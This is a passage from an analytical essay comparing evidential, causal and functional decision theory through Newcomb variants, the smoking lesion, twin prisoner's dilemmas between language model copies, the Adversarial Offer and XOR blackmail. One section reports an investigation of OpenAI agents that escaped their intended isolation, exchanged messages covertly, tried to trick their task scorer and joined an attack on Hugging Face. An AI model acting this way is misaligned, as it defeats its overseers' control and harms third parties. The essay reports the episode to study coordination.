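These thresholds all apply to EDT. An FDT agent's choice depends on both how accurate the forecast is and whether it came from modelling her decision procedure.

Neal describes how an ordinary forecaster could do well without modelling anyone's reasoning. The forecaster sorts people into groups by facts such as age, birthplace or education, and finds out how often each group takes one box. In one example, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a group in which 55% do. By predicting one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a randomly chosen 14% or so of the larger group, the forecaster is right 77% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

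A little experimental evidence suggests that such forecasts can work. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem from their earlier answers. The program did not exist, but the researchers later found a simple rule, based on those answers, that would have been right about 70% of the time. Neal notes that this figure is probably too high, because they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people. But the prize was over ten times the guaranteed amount, so EDT and CDT would have recommended different choices even if the rule had been right only 55% of the time.

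Suppose that two predictors are each right 77% of the time, with the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. One uses demographic facts about the agent, such as her birthplace. The other runs a simulation of her that reproduces her choice 77% of the time. An EDT agent takes one box in both cases, because one box has an expected value of $770,000 and both boxes have an expected value of $231,000. A CDT agent who is sure that she is not the simulation takes both boxes in both cases. An FDT agent takes one box against the simulator but both against the demographic predictor, because her birthplace would be the same whatever her decision procedure returned. Like the smoking lesion, the demographic prediction is correlated with her choice but doesn't depend on her reasoning.

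A predictor may also mix the two methods, and then an FDT agent counts only the accuracy that comes from simulation. Suppose the sure sum is $500,000, and the predictor runs a perfect simulation in one case out of five and uses demographic records that are right 75% of the time in the other four. She is right 80% of the time overall, which is above the 75% threshold, so EDT recommends one box ($800,000 against $700,000). The FDT agent reasons that changing its procedure's output would change the forecast only when she simulates. Taking one box would therefore gain it an expected $200,000 but lose the sure $500,000, so it takes both boxes.

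The line between the two kinds of prediction is less clear for software than for people. Suppose a forecaster has never seen an AI system's code but has records of what a thousand earlier instances of it did. Those instances ran the same procedure, so an FDT agent should treat the records much as it would treat a simulation. If the records instead come from an earlier version, or from a competitor's product trained on similar data, it is unclear how much of the correlation the agent should count. There is no settled method for drawing FDT's graph, so it is unclear what FDT recommends in these cases, even if everyone agrees on the forecaster's accuracy.

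### What Neal's analysis adds

Neal argues that a moderately accurate version of Newcomb's problem, which people often dismiss as science fiction, needs only statistics, money and some deception while collecting the data. The agent must also know too little about her group and the forecaster's method to work out the forecast before choosing. In that case, he accepts that EDT and CDT disagree, and he sides with CDT.

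He argues that some set of shared causes, such as upbringing, reading or genes, links the agent's choice with the choices of the people in the data. If she knew exactly what those causes were, she would see that taking both boxes paid $1,000 more. Since this is true of every possible set of causes, taking both boxes also pays $1,000 more when she does not know which set is the real one.

Neal supports this with a case in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. She fills the opaque box for all participants if most people take one box, and for none of them if most take both. Participants know that 80% of them make the same choice, but not which choice it is. Someone who takes one box and considers herself typical should be 80% confident that the opaque box is full, so EDT recommends taking one. Yet all participants find the same thing in the opaque box, so those who take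 both always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, and the objection that two-boxers end up poorer does not apply.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, rejects the inference from what an agent should do when she knows the causes to what she should do when she doesn't. Her act is a sign of what is in the box only until she learns the causes, so Ahmed regards these as two different problems that can have different answers. He says that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT. Neal's example still shows that an agent can estimate a high success rate even when one-boxers do no better than two-boxers. An FDT agent would agree with Neal about the example unless she thought that many of the other participants shared her procedure.

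For Neal, CDT and EDT conflict only when the predictor is moderately accurate, and they agree again when it is very accurate. He argues that nobody could predict people 99.99% of the time without simulating their thoughts in detail. On the view of consciousness he assumes, the simulation would be a conscious being that could not tell whether it was the original. An agent in this position should give equal weight to being the real participant, who loses $1,000 by taking one box, and to being the simulation, whose choice to take one box puts $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. CDT then values taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both, so it agrees with EDT.

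This last result depends on the simulation wanting the real participant to get the money. If each cares only about itself, the simulation gains nothing either way, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. The claim that high accuracy requires simulation is also less convincing for software. A predictor with an AI's source code might find the line that determines the choice and forecast it perfectly without running anything that could wonder whether it was the original. Everitt and colleagues note that access to source code could make predictions of AI systems more accurate than predictions of people. Neal himself says it is not clear whether the correct choice for an AI is the same as for a human.

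### Randomising

An agent can make herself harder to predict by choosing at random. If she tosses a fair coin that the predictor cannot foresee, the predictor will be right only half the time on average. This helps when the predictor is working against her. Suppose there is $100 behind whichever of two doors the predictor expects her not to open. An agent who is predictable 99% of the time gets $1 on average, but tossing the coin raises that to $50.

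In Newcomb's problem, the effect of randomising depends on how the predictor treats agents who randomise. Suppose she can tell how the agent's coin is weighted but not how it will land, and she predicts the more likely act. An agent whose coin favours one box by 51 to 49 always finds the million and takes the extra $1,000 49% of the time, for an average of $1,000,490. Nozick ruled this out by having the predictor leave the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal thinks this is unmotivated, since randomising is a normal strategy in games. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested a predictor who fills the box with the same probability that the agent takes one box. Randomising then gains nothing, and EDT recommends taking one box for certain while CDT recommends taking both for certain.

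The 51–49 trick also requires the agent to follow the coin. She knows how it is weighted, so before tossing it she can work out that the opaque box is full. If the coin then lands on taking one box, she should ignore it and take both, according to both EDT and CDT. A predictor who foresees this will leave the box empty. Only an agent who is bound to follow the coin, or who sticks to the policy that looked best beforehand, can collect the extra money.

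Neal finds one case in which randomising earns more without such a commitment. The predictor runs three simulations, each of which chooses randomly and independently, and predicts whatever the majority choose. The best policy is to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. This earns the real participant about 17 cents extra on average, while the risk that at least two simulations take both boxes, which would leave the box empty, costs her about 8 cents. Neal takes the net gain of about 8 cents as proof that an agent should not treat herself and her simulations as one person who must always make the same choice.

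Randomising hurts an agent who benefits from others predicting her correctly. If two copies in the prisoner's dilemma each toss their own fair coin, the four outcomes are equally likely and each copy averages 0.5, half of what each would get if both cooperated. Randomising also gives no protection against a predictor who can reproduce the random numbers. Programs usually generate these with a formula that starts from a stored value, and a predictor who has that value can use the formula to compute the same numbers.

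### How much disagreement noise removes

Whether the theories disagree depends on the stakes as well as the predictor's accuracy. If a predictor is right 60% of the time about both kinds of choice, EDT and CDT disagree whenever the sure sum is less than a fifth of the prize. At 90% they disagree whenever it is less than four fifths. At 51% they still disagree if the sure sum is less than a fiftieth of the prize, as it is in Newcomb's original problem. FDT agrees with EDT in these cases only if enough of the predictor's accuracy comes from modelling the agent's procedure. Disagreement is rarer when predictions are less accurate, but EDT and CDT will still disagree over a large enough prize if the forecast is better than chance.

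## Whether real situations separate the theories

Sceptics accept that people's acts are often correlated with things the acts do not cause. The second half of their argument is that people usually know enough about themselves to remove the correlation before they choose, which philosophers call screening off. Once an agent has the relevant knowledge, her act is evidence only of its effects, so EDT and CDT recommend the same act. A forecaster can still predict her act much better than chance by relying on facts she already knows, and an onlooker who knows less about her may still see a strong correlation.

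### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The smoking lesion problem shows how screening off works. EDT seemed to tell the agent to give up a harmless pleasure worth $1,000 to her, because smoking would be a sign that she had the lesion and would get a cancer she would pay $1,000,000 to avoid.

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that EDT recommends no such thing, since the agent can notice her craving before she decides. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, because she feels the craving much as she would feel a tickle. Ahmed, in the fourth chapter of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), sets it out roughly like this:

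1. The lesion makes people smoke only by affecting their beliefs and desires before they decide.
2. The agent knows her own beliefs and desires well enough that smoking would tell her nothing more about them.
3. Therefore smoking would tell her nothing more about whether she has the lesion, and EDT lets her smoke.

Suppose that 1,000 people have the lesion and 1,000 do not. The lesion gives 90% of its carriers a craving to smoke, and 10% of the others also have the craving. Of the people with the craving, 80% smoke, as do 10% of the people without it.

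| | Has the lesion | No lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, smokes | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| Craving, abstains | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| No craving, smokes | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| No craving, abstains | 90 | 810 | 10% |

Overall, 81% of smokers have the lesion and only 25% of abstainers do. For an agent who knows nothing about her cravings, the expected loss from the lesion is therefore about $554,000 higher if she smokes, which far outweighs the $1,000 of pleasure. If she knows that she has the craving, her chance of having the lesion is 90% whether she smokes or not. Smoking then gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking.

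Ahmed's first premise fails if the lesion affects how people reason as well as what they want. For example, the lesion might make people find certain arguments for smoking convincing. An agent would then learn that she was susceptible to those arguments only by finishing her deliberation, so her conclusion would still give her new evidence about whether she has the lesion.

The second premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose the agent can tell whether she has a craving only 95% of the time. Among people who think they have one, about 89% of the smokers and 75% of the abstainers have the lesion. The bad news from smoking is still equivalent to a loss of about $145,000, so EDT tells her to abstain. Even if she were right about her cravings 99.9% of the time, the equivalent loss would be about $3,400, which is more than the pleasure is worth. When the stakes are this lopsided, small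 gaps in self-knowledge are enough for the theories to give different advice.

Defenders of EDT can answer that these statistics describe people who smoke or abstain for ordinary reasons. An agent who abstains because of an EDT calculation is not a typical abstainer, so her abstaining is little evidence about her cravings. Eells proposed a stronger version, the metatickle defence, in which the agent notices which way she is leaning as she deliberates. Suppose she leans 70% towards taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor's forecast depended only on such leanings. Given her leaning, the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever act she performs, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. She then leans further towards taking both, notices this, and repeats the reasoning until she decides to take both, as a CDT agent would.

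Critics have used models of this kind of deliberation to argue that the tickle defence fails. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that it works for some deliberative processes, though he calls his proposal modest. The defence seems to need a predictor who responded to something the agent can notice before she decides. A predictor who simulated her whole deliberation would know the result before she did, and she couldn't learn that result by attending to her current leaning.

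### Faces, poker and job interviews

Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, thinks Newcomb-like problems are common in everyday life. In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, he argues that perfect predictors and copies are just the clearest cases. He says a person faces a Newcomb-like problem whenever information about how she will decide leaks through a channel she does not control and other people act on it. People constantly leak such information through their faces, posture and tone of voice, and others form impressions almost instantly.

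Soares gives an example from his time at Google, where he needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project. He pitched it differently to each, based on how he expected them to decide. This shows that people often predict each other, but not that the theories disagree, because a team lead would approve or reject the pitch for the same reasons under CDT as under EDT. Soares accepts that many such cases cause no trouble for CDT, and that people usually cope with the others because they care about honour, fairness and their reputations.

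Anthony DiGiovanni, who researches conflict between AI systems, replied in 2023 in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He thinks Soares's examples stop being Newcomb-like once the agent takes into account what she knows about herself. He also does not count a case as Newcomb-like if the non-causal link is too weak to affect what the agent should do.

Suppose a woman is thinking of cheating her business partner, who can read some of this in her expression. Soares worries that a CDT agent will reason that her face has already given its signal, so she may as well cheat, and that her partner will anticipate this. DiGiovanni replies that seriously considering the betrayal causes the expression. Once she knows she is considering it, going through with it makes the signal no worse, and EDT agrees with CDT. If she wants her partner to trust her, she needs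 a habit of not considering betrayal, and a CDT agent can cultivate that habit for its effects.

DiGiovanni is right about people who know themselves reasonably well. Soares also mentions two acquaintances who cannot hold down jobs and blame bad luck, although he thinks the cause is their own unreliable manner. Because they do not know what they are like, they could learn from their acts how others see them. But employers also notice when someone misses work, and a CDT agent would consider this ordinary effect. These two people mainly lack an accurate model of the consequences of what they do.

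Poker is the weakest of Soares's examples. DiGiovanni says that keeping a poker face is just controlling one's expressions to send profitable signals. A commenter objected that a player who tries to look as if she will not fold is in a different state from one who definitely will not fold. That is true, but it doesn't make the choice Newcomb-like. Suppose a player bets $100 on a worthless hand to win a $100 pot, and her nerves reveal the bluff 70% of the time. If the bet causes her nerves, a CDT agent would count them among the bet's effects, calculate that bluffing is worth 0.3 × $100 − 0.7 × $100 = −$40, and not bluff.

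The job interview is harder to judge. In Soares's version, the candidate makes an impression before she acts. If she knows she will act boldly, she comes across as confident, and if she knows she will act timidly, she comes across as shy.

| | Comes across as confident | Comes across as shy |
|---|---|---|
| Acts boldly | $100,000 | −$10 |
| Acts timidly | $100,000 | $0 |

A CDT candidate who is already in the interview reasons that timidity is never worse than boldness and may save her $10. She therefore expects to be timid, comes across as shy and doesn't get the job. Soares notes that she could have prevented this by committing to boldness beforehand, though he says this would mean not using causal reasoning in the interview. DiGiovanni answers that a commitment only removes options, so keeping it wouldn't violate CDT. If she hasn't committed and notices that she is being shy, she can't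 undo the impression she has already made by suddenly acting boldly. Boldness correlates with confidence among people who are bold for the usual reasons, but it may not for someone who is bold because she read an argument about decision theory.

DiGiovanni grants that the candidate's introspection is imperfect but thinks it is plausibly good enough. With Soares's payoffs, it would have to be nearly perfect. Boldness costs only $10 and $100,000 is at stake, so EDT would recommend it if acting boldly raised her estimate of her chance of having seemed confident by more than 0.01 percentage points. If boldness cost a shy candidate $20,000, her estimate might have to rise by as much as 20 points. Soares's example therefore depends on the payoffs he chose, and it isn't clear that real interviews are so lopsided. In a real interview, acting boldly may also change the interviewer's mind, which is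 a reason for boldness under CDT too.

Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* suggests that voting may be the most realistic example. If a voter is similar to many other people, her decision to vote is evidence that they will vote too. But if she has seen the polls, she already knows most of what her decision could tell her about other voters. The sceptic seems to be right about most everyday cases, either because the supposed correlation is ordinary cause and effect or because the agent already has the relevant information. The exceptions are cases where the agent knows little about herself and could gain a lot by giving up little.

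### Why AI systems may be different

People usually know more about their own intentions than observers do, but an AI system may know less about itself than its developer does. A developer can run the system thousands of times in the same situation and count how often it makes each choice, without telling it the results. Reading the code can be enough to predict a simple program, but a language model's weights are much harder to interpret, so running the model is usually more practical.

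Suppose a developer runs a language model 1,000 times on Newcomb's problem. If the model takes one box in most of these runs, the developer puts $1 million in the opaque box for a final run that counts. The developer tells the model about the test but not its result, and the model starts by assigning equal probability to every rate of taking one box, from 0% to 100%. By the model's estimate, the test then has about a 75% chance of correctly predicting its final choice. EDT recommends taking one box, which has an expected payoff of $750,000, compared with $251,000 for taking both, while CDT recommends taking both.

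If the developer shows the model the test results, they screen off its final choice from the forecast, so the choice is no longer evidence about the forecast. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. FDT recommends taking one box whether or not the model sees the results, because the model's own decision procedure produced them.

### How correlated two copies are

Copies of a language model share the same weights, but they can choose differently even when they also have the same prompt, so they are less ideal cases for cooperation than they seem. A language model normally calculates a probability for each possible next word and then samples one. Two copies with the same prompt have the same probability of cooperating, but each samples separately, so if that probability is 50%, their choices match only half the time.

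Whether one copy's act is evidence about the other's depends on how uncertain the copy is about its own tendency. Call the shared probability of cooperating p. A copy that knew p exactly would learn nothing about the other copy from its own act. A copy that does not know p should raise its estimate if it finds itself cooperating. Let μ be its average estimate of p, and let V be the variance of its beliefs about p, which is the average squared distance from μ. Then:

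P(other cooperates | I cooperate) = μ + V / μ

P(other cooperates | I defect) = μ − V / (1 − μ)

The difference between the two is V / (μ(1 − μ)). The denominator is the variance of the act, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, so the difference is the share of that variance that comes from uncertainty about p. The rest comes from random sampling.

With the usual payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other copy's by 2. An EDT agent therefore cooperates if its cooperation raises the probability that the other copy cooperates by more than one half. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note about training Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6, states the resulting rule in terms of variance. At these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating with a copy only if the agent's uncertainty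 about its own tendency to cooperate explains more than half of the variance of the act.

The table applies the rule to four possible beliefs about p, each with an average of 50%.

| What the copy believes about p | Variance V | Share of the act's variance | Match rate | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p is exactly 50% | 0 | none | 50% | 0 | 1 | defect |
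| Every value is equally likely | 1/12 (about 0.083) | one third | 67% | 0.33 | 0.67 | defect |
| Values near 0% and 100% are more likely (the "Jeffreys prior") | 0.125 | half | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| Equally likely to be always or never | 0.25 | all | 100% | 1 | 0 | cooperate |

When the average is 50%, the match rate is 1/2 + 2V, so the variance cut-off of 0.125 means a match rate of 75%, the same threshold as for any imperfect copy at these payoffs. The cut-off is different for other averages. With an average of 90%, EDT recommends cooperating only if the variance exceeds 0.045, which corresponds to a match rate of 91%.

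It is unclear which of these beliefs a language model should have. The note compares the problem to estimating how often one plays paper in rock-paper-scissors, which most people could not do by introspection. A model that samples with no randomness and reads the same prompt as its copy is close to the "always or never" case, so EDT recommends cooperating. A model that could test itself would soon be in the opposite position. If it initially treats every value of p as equally likely, watching ten of its own runs reduces the share of the variance explained from a third to a thirteenth, however those runs turn out. Published test results in the model's training data could have the same effect.

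EDT's recommendation also depends on the stakes. If cooperating lowers a copy's payoff by 1 and raises the other copy's by g, EDT recommends cooperating when the share is greater than 1/g. Under EDT, a copy that treats every value of p as equally likely should cooperate if g is greater than 3. After the copy watches ten of its own runs, that threshold rises to 13.

Copies at work usually have different instructions, documents and conversation histories, so their tendencies may differ, which weakens the link further. The researchers who trained Kimi picked 32 prompts on which its initial rate of cooperation varied, although every prompt described a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance with the same prompt. If two copies have different prompts and the correlation between their tendencies is r, the share in the rule must be multiplied by r, provided the copies are equally uncertain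 about their own tendencies. If the correlation is one half and every tendency is equally likely, EDT recommends cooperating only if the gift is more than six times the cost.

An FDT agent instead chooses the probability of cooperating that its procedure should produce, knowing that the other copy will have the same one. If both cooperate with probability p, each pays p and receives 2p on average, for a gain of p, so the best choice is to cooperate for certain. Knowing its past behavior does not change this calculation. Different prompts do matter, because the agent must decide whether two copies reading different documents are still running the same procedure on the same problem.

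### Copies that can communicate

All of these calculations assume that the copies cannot communicate, but in practice they often can. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a large example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI after the company's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws and had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages in a system they used to install software, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

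METR found that some agents formed teams with "exact duplicates" that had the same task. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of the work. Many of the agents were trying to trick the program that scored their tasks, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group.

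This coordination went through an ordinary causal channel. An agent posts a message, another reads it and acts differently, and the first agent benefits. A CDT agent has as much reason as an EDT or FDT agent to send such a message. A CDT agent might also take risks for the group, as some of these agents did, if it cared about the other agents' success or expected their help in return. The episode is good evidence that AI agents can coordinate on a large scale, but little evidence about which decision theory they follow.

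Communication can also remove the correlation that EDT relies on. If another copy posts convincing proof that it has already done its part, the agent's choice is no longer evidence about what that copy did. An EDT agent that cares only about its own payoff, and expects no further dealings with the copy, would keep the benefit and do nothing in return, as a CDT agent would. An FDT agent would still do its part if the copy had based its decision to go first on a prediction of what the agent's procedure would do.

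## Losing money to a predictor

A CDT agent gains $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, and she can argue that the million was never available to her. CDT would be harder to defend if it told her to hand over money when she could have walked away for free. Gallow's game with two doors suggests how that could happen, since a predictable agent who had to pay to open a door would usually get nothing for her money.

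### The Adversarial Offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale called the Adversarial Offer. A seller has two closed boxes priced at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy and left any other box empty. The buyer and seller agree that her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer cannot randomize his choice in a way she can't predict.

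The box the buyer chooses contains $3 only if the predictor was wrong, which happens 25% of the time. Since the box costs $1, buying it loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) does this calculation and doesn't buy.

A CDT agent bases his decision on what he thinks is in the boxes before he takes his own choice into account. Let b₁, b₂ and n be his probabilities that the predictor expected him to buy the first box, the second box or neither, so b₁ + b₂ + n = 1.

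Chance that the first box has money: b₂ + n

Chance that the second box has money: b₁ + n

These probabilities add up to 1 + n, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. That box looks worth at least $1.50 to the CDT agent, so he buys it, expecting to gain at least 50 cents. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty and worth only 75 cents, as he knew beforehand he would.

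An FDT agent refuses to buy a box if the forecast came from modelling his decision procedure. If it came from demographic records, he treats the contents of the boxes as independent of his choice, as he does in Newcomb's problem with a demographic predictor. He therefore buys a box and loses money, as the CDT agent does.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer could keep his money by doing nothing, unlike the losers in a problem built to reward followers of a rival theory. The seller also makes a profit, which gives him a reason to set up the situation, whereas nobody has much reason to set up Newcomb's problem and give away a million dollars.

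### How small an edge the seller needs

The example would still work with numbers less favorable to the buyer. Let V be the prize in each filled box, c the price, and p the probability that the seller has correctly predicted which box the buyer buys.

A CDT agent buys, whatever he believes about the forecast, if c < V/2

The buyer loses on average if (1 − p) × V < c, which means p > 1 − c/V

If the seller sets the price just under half the prize, she needs to be right only slightly more than half the time to profit. This agrees with Oesterheld and Conitzer, who keep the price at $1, write the accuracy as 1/2 + ε, and find that the seller profits with any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). For 75% accuracy, ε is 0.25 and the range is $2 to $4, which includes the $3 prize they use.

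| Seller's accuracy | Profitable prizes at a price of $1 | Most she can make per sale, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2 to $2.04 | about 2 cents |
| 55% | $2 to $2.22 | about 10 cents |
| 75% | $2 to $4 | about 50 cents |
| 99% | $2 to $100 | about 98 cents |

In Newcomb's problem, the accuracy threshold was low because the prize was a thousand times the sure sum. Here the seller can choose terms that suit her accuracy, but a small edge still gives her only a small profit. At 51% accuracy, she must sell about 50,000 boxes at $1 each to make $1,000. She must also avoid predicting that someone will buy neither box when they go on to buy one, because she will have filled both.

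Rock-paper-scissors has a similar structure, and most people's moves follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. Suppose the program's owner paid $6 for every round the human won and charged $5 for every round the human lost. Whatever a CDT player thinks the program will do, he values the three moves at 33 cents on average, so at least one looks profitable and he plays. At the program's reported record, if a third of rounds are draws, he wins about 26% of rounds, loses about 41%, and loses an average of about 52 cents a round.

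### Turning an average loss into a certain one

A buyer in the Adversarial Offer sometimes makes money, so Oesterheld and Conitzer also wanted a Dutch book, which is a set of deals that together guarantee a loss. To get one, they added a step before the sale. Letting the buyer return his box for a small fee after the sale might not work, even though he regrets the purchase as soon as he has made it. A CDT agent who knows he can return the box may foresee that he will, and so not buy it.

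The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will decide on Tuesday whether to buy a box. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents, without trying to predict whether he will accept. On Monday, the buyer estimates the result of his Tuesday purchase as an outsider would. He expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. If he had refused both offers, he would have lost nothing.

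The argument assumes that the buyer knows the rules, believes the 75% figure, expects to follow CDT on Tuesday and cannot make a binding promise on Monday not to buy. He need not follow CDT on Monday, since an EDT agent who knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. The seller needs no inside information, because an outside predictor could fill the boxes and give them to the seller sealed.

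CDT also gives different advice at different times in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor examines her, a CDT agent would pay to bind herself to taking one box, but afterwards she takes both. A causal theorist can justify the change because the agent could influence the prediction only before the examination. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the prediction is already fixed on both days. She also learns nothing in between.

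Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* derives a certain loss in another way. In the story "Death in Damascus", a traveller may stay in the city or flee, and Death, who predicts her choice infallibly, waits wherever she will be. A CDT agent who has no idea where Death is gives herself a 50% chance of surviving whether she stays or flees. As she chooses, someone sells her, for 1 unit of utility, a ticket that pays 3 if she survives, so she expects to gain 0.5. Once she has chosen, she is sure that she will die and sells the ticket back for 0.5, which guarantees a loss of 0.5. Foreseeing the second trade does not protect her, because the trader will offer the same deal even if she has no ticket. Demski notes that this kind of loss shrinks as the act becomes less probable, so differences between causal and evidential estimates matter little for acts the agent will almost never perform.

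### Refusing after enough losses

The buyer keeps buying even after opening many empty boxes, though a causal theorist might expect him to stop. He learns nothing new from the empty boxes, since he knew from the start that three in four would be empty. Whatever he believes about the latest forecast, his calculation favours buying. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) concludes that a CDT system would voluntarily keep playing a game of this kind while losing round after round.

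That conclusion holds if each round is separate. If the seller bases tomorrow's forecast on what the buyer did today, a CDT agent would consider how refusing affects later rounds. After several refusals she will expect another and put $3 in both boxes, and then he can buy one and gain $2. A seller who always deals with strangers, or who examines a new copy of a program each time, gives the buyer no such reason to refuse.

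Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider altering CDT so that the agent follows the policy he would have committed to earlier. Such an agent avoids the certain loss by declining Monday's offer, because refusing both offers is sure to leave him 20 cents better off than paying. He can still lose money on average, because the forecast was fixed on Sunday and a policy of buying the better-looking box therefore seems to him to gain 50 cents or more. The change makes no difference in the original one-step sale. It also makes choices depend on irrelevant events. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have chosen at her first decision, she takes one box, because she made the peppermint decision before the scan. Without the peppermint, her first decision would come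 after the scan and she would take both boxes.

### Deliberation and randomising

A CDT agent can also deliberate as in the metatickle defence, treating his own leanings as evidence about the forecast until they settle. In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer who leans towards one box comes to think that the money is in the other, so his leanings settle at even odds. He then expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying either box, which is still better than refusing, so deliberation alone does not stop him from buying. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, finds the same problem in a related case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, where the agent may take a guaranteed $40 instead of guessing which box a hostile predictor has left full. The more she deliberates, the less likely she is to take the $40.

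Solomon's own defence is that a causal theorist can be averse to risk. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which an agent gives good outcomes less weight than their probability, for example by squaring it. At even odds, a box in the Adversarial Offer is then worth −$1 + 0.5² × $3 = −$0.25, and the buyer refuses. But the surer he is that he will refuse, the more he should suspect that both boxes are full, and once he puts the chance for either box above about 58% he will want to buy it. The seller can also raise the prize, because a buyer who squares probabilities always buys when the price is below a quarter of the prize. A seller who is right more than 75% of the time can therefore still profit from him, though without risk aversion she would need to be right only just over 50% of the time.

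In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the claim that CDT tells anyone to buy. In his version of CDT, an act is rational only if it still looks best to an agent who knows she is about to do it. Neither buying a box nor refusing passes this test. A buyer who is about to take one box will prefer the other, and one who is about to refuse will think that both are full. Schwarz says the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer's choice is effectively random and she earns 50 cents on average, while an EDT agent earns nothing.

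If the seller can foresee how the buyer's deliberation will end, that deliberation has no stable state to reach. Schwarz thinks that refusing is intuitively better than buying, but he could also understand the view that no option is rational or irrational here. Elsewhere, he says he is unsure what to say about such problems. His version of CDT therefore does not endorse the loss, but it does not clearly require refusing either, so a programmer would have to add that instruction.

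A buyer who picks a box by tossing a coin also earns 50 cents on average if the seller cannot predict the toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that ordinary CDT never strictly prefers the coin. An agent who breaks ties alphabetically will not use it, and a seller may remove the tie by adding one cent to one box. She can also watch for randomising and empty both boxes when she sees it. A CDT agent then avoids the coin because using it would cause her to empty the boxes, and buys a box predictably, as before.

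Declining to assign exact probabilities works better. A cautious buyer considers several possible beliefs, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. He judges each option by the belief that makes it look worst, so both boxes look like losses and he buys neither. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that gives him an extra $1,000 under every belief he considers. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard this as one of the substantial changes that could rescue CDT. The drawback is that he will also turn down good bets, such as one offered by a seller who fills one of two boxes without trying to predict the buyer's choice.

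### Whether the buyer should believe the 75%

The argument also works only if the buyer believes that the seller is 75% accurate about him in particular. Neal questions a similar assumption in "Newcomb insurance", a game of Arif Ahmed's in which the agent chooses one or two boxes and then bets on whether the predictor foresaw the choice. Whichever choice a CDT agent makes, she thinks the other would have been better. Neal imagines that she has a button that switches her tentative choice and a deadline whose exact time she doesn't know. She keeps pressing the button, so her final choice depends on when time runs out. A forecaster who relies on facts such as her age or education could hardly predict that, so she shouldn't assume that his overall accuracy applies to her. Neal concludes that nobody could set up the game without something like a simulation of her thoughts.

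The same doubt would help a buyer in the Adversarial Offer who kept changing his mind unpredictably, but not one who compares the boxes once and buys the better-looking one. It also would not help a deterministic program whose source code the seller has, because she can run the program, including its button-pressing, and see where it stops.

According to Schwarz, some philosophers hold more generally that a deliberating agent should not treat her own acts as evidence about the past. EDT would then agree with CDT in Newcomb's problem, but a buyer who believed this would still lose money here. She would value the better-looking box at $1.50 or more, buy it, and find it empty three times out of four.

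### The termite letter

EDT avoids the Adversarial Offer but loses money to a different scheme, which Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail ("XOR" means that exactly one of two statements is true). A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay if she received a letter asking for $1,000. The letter says that the predictor sent it because exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not.

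Suppose the letter arrives and the predictor is never wrong. If the homeowner pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. Paying is much better news, so an EDT agent pays, even though paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

A CDT agent refuses to pay because the termites are either there or not, and paying costs $1,000 in both cases. An FDT agent also refuses, but it decides by comparing policies.

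| Homeowner's policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, pays $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

The agent's policy affects whether she gets the letter when her house has termites or when it doesn't, but termites are equally common under both policies, so paying costs $990 more on average. An EDT agent can see this before the letter comes, and would commit to refusing. Her mistake comes from reconsidering after the letter arrives, so an EDT agent who chose updatelessly would not pay.

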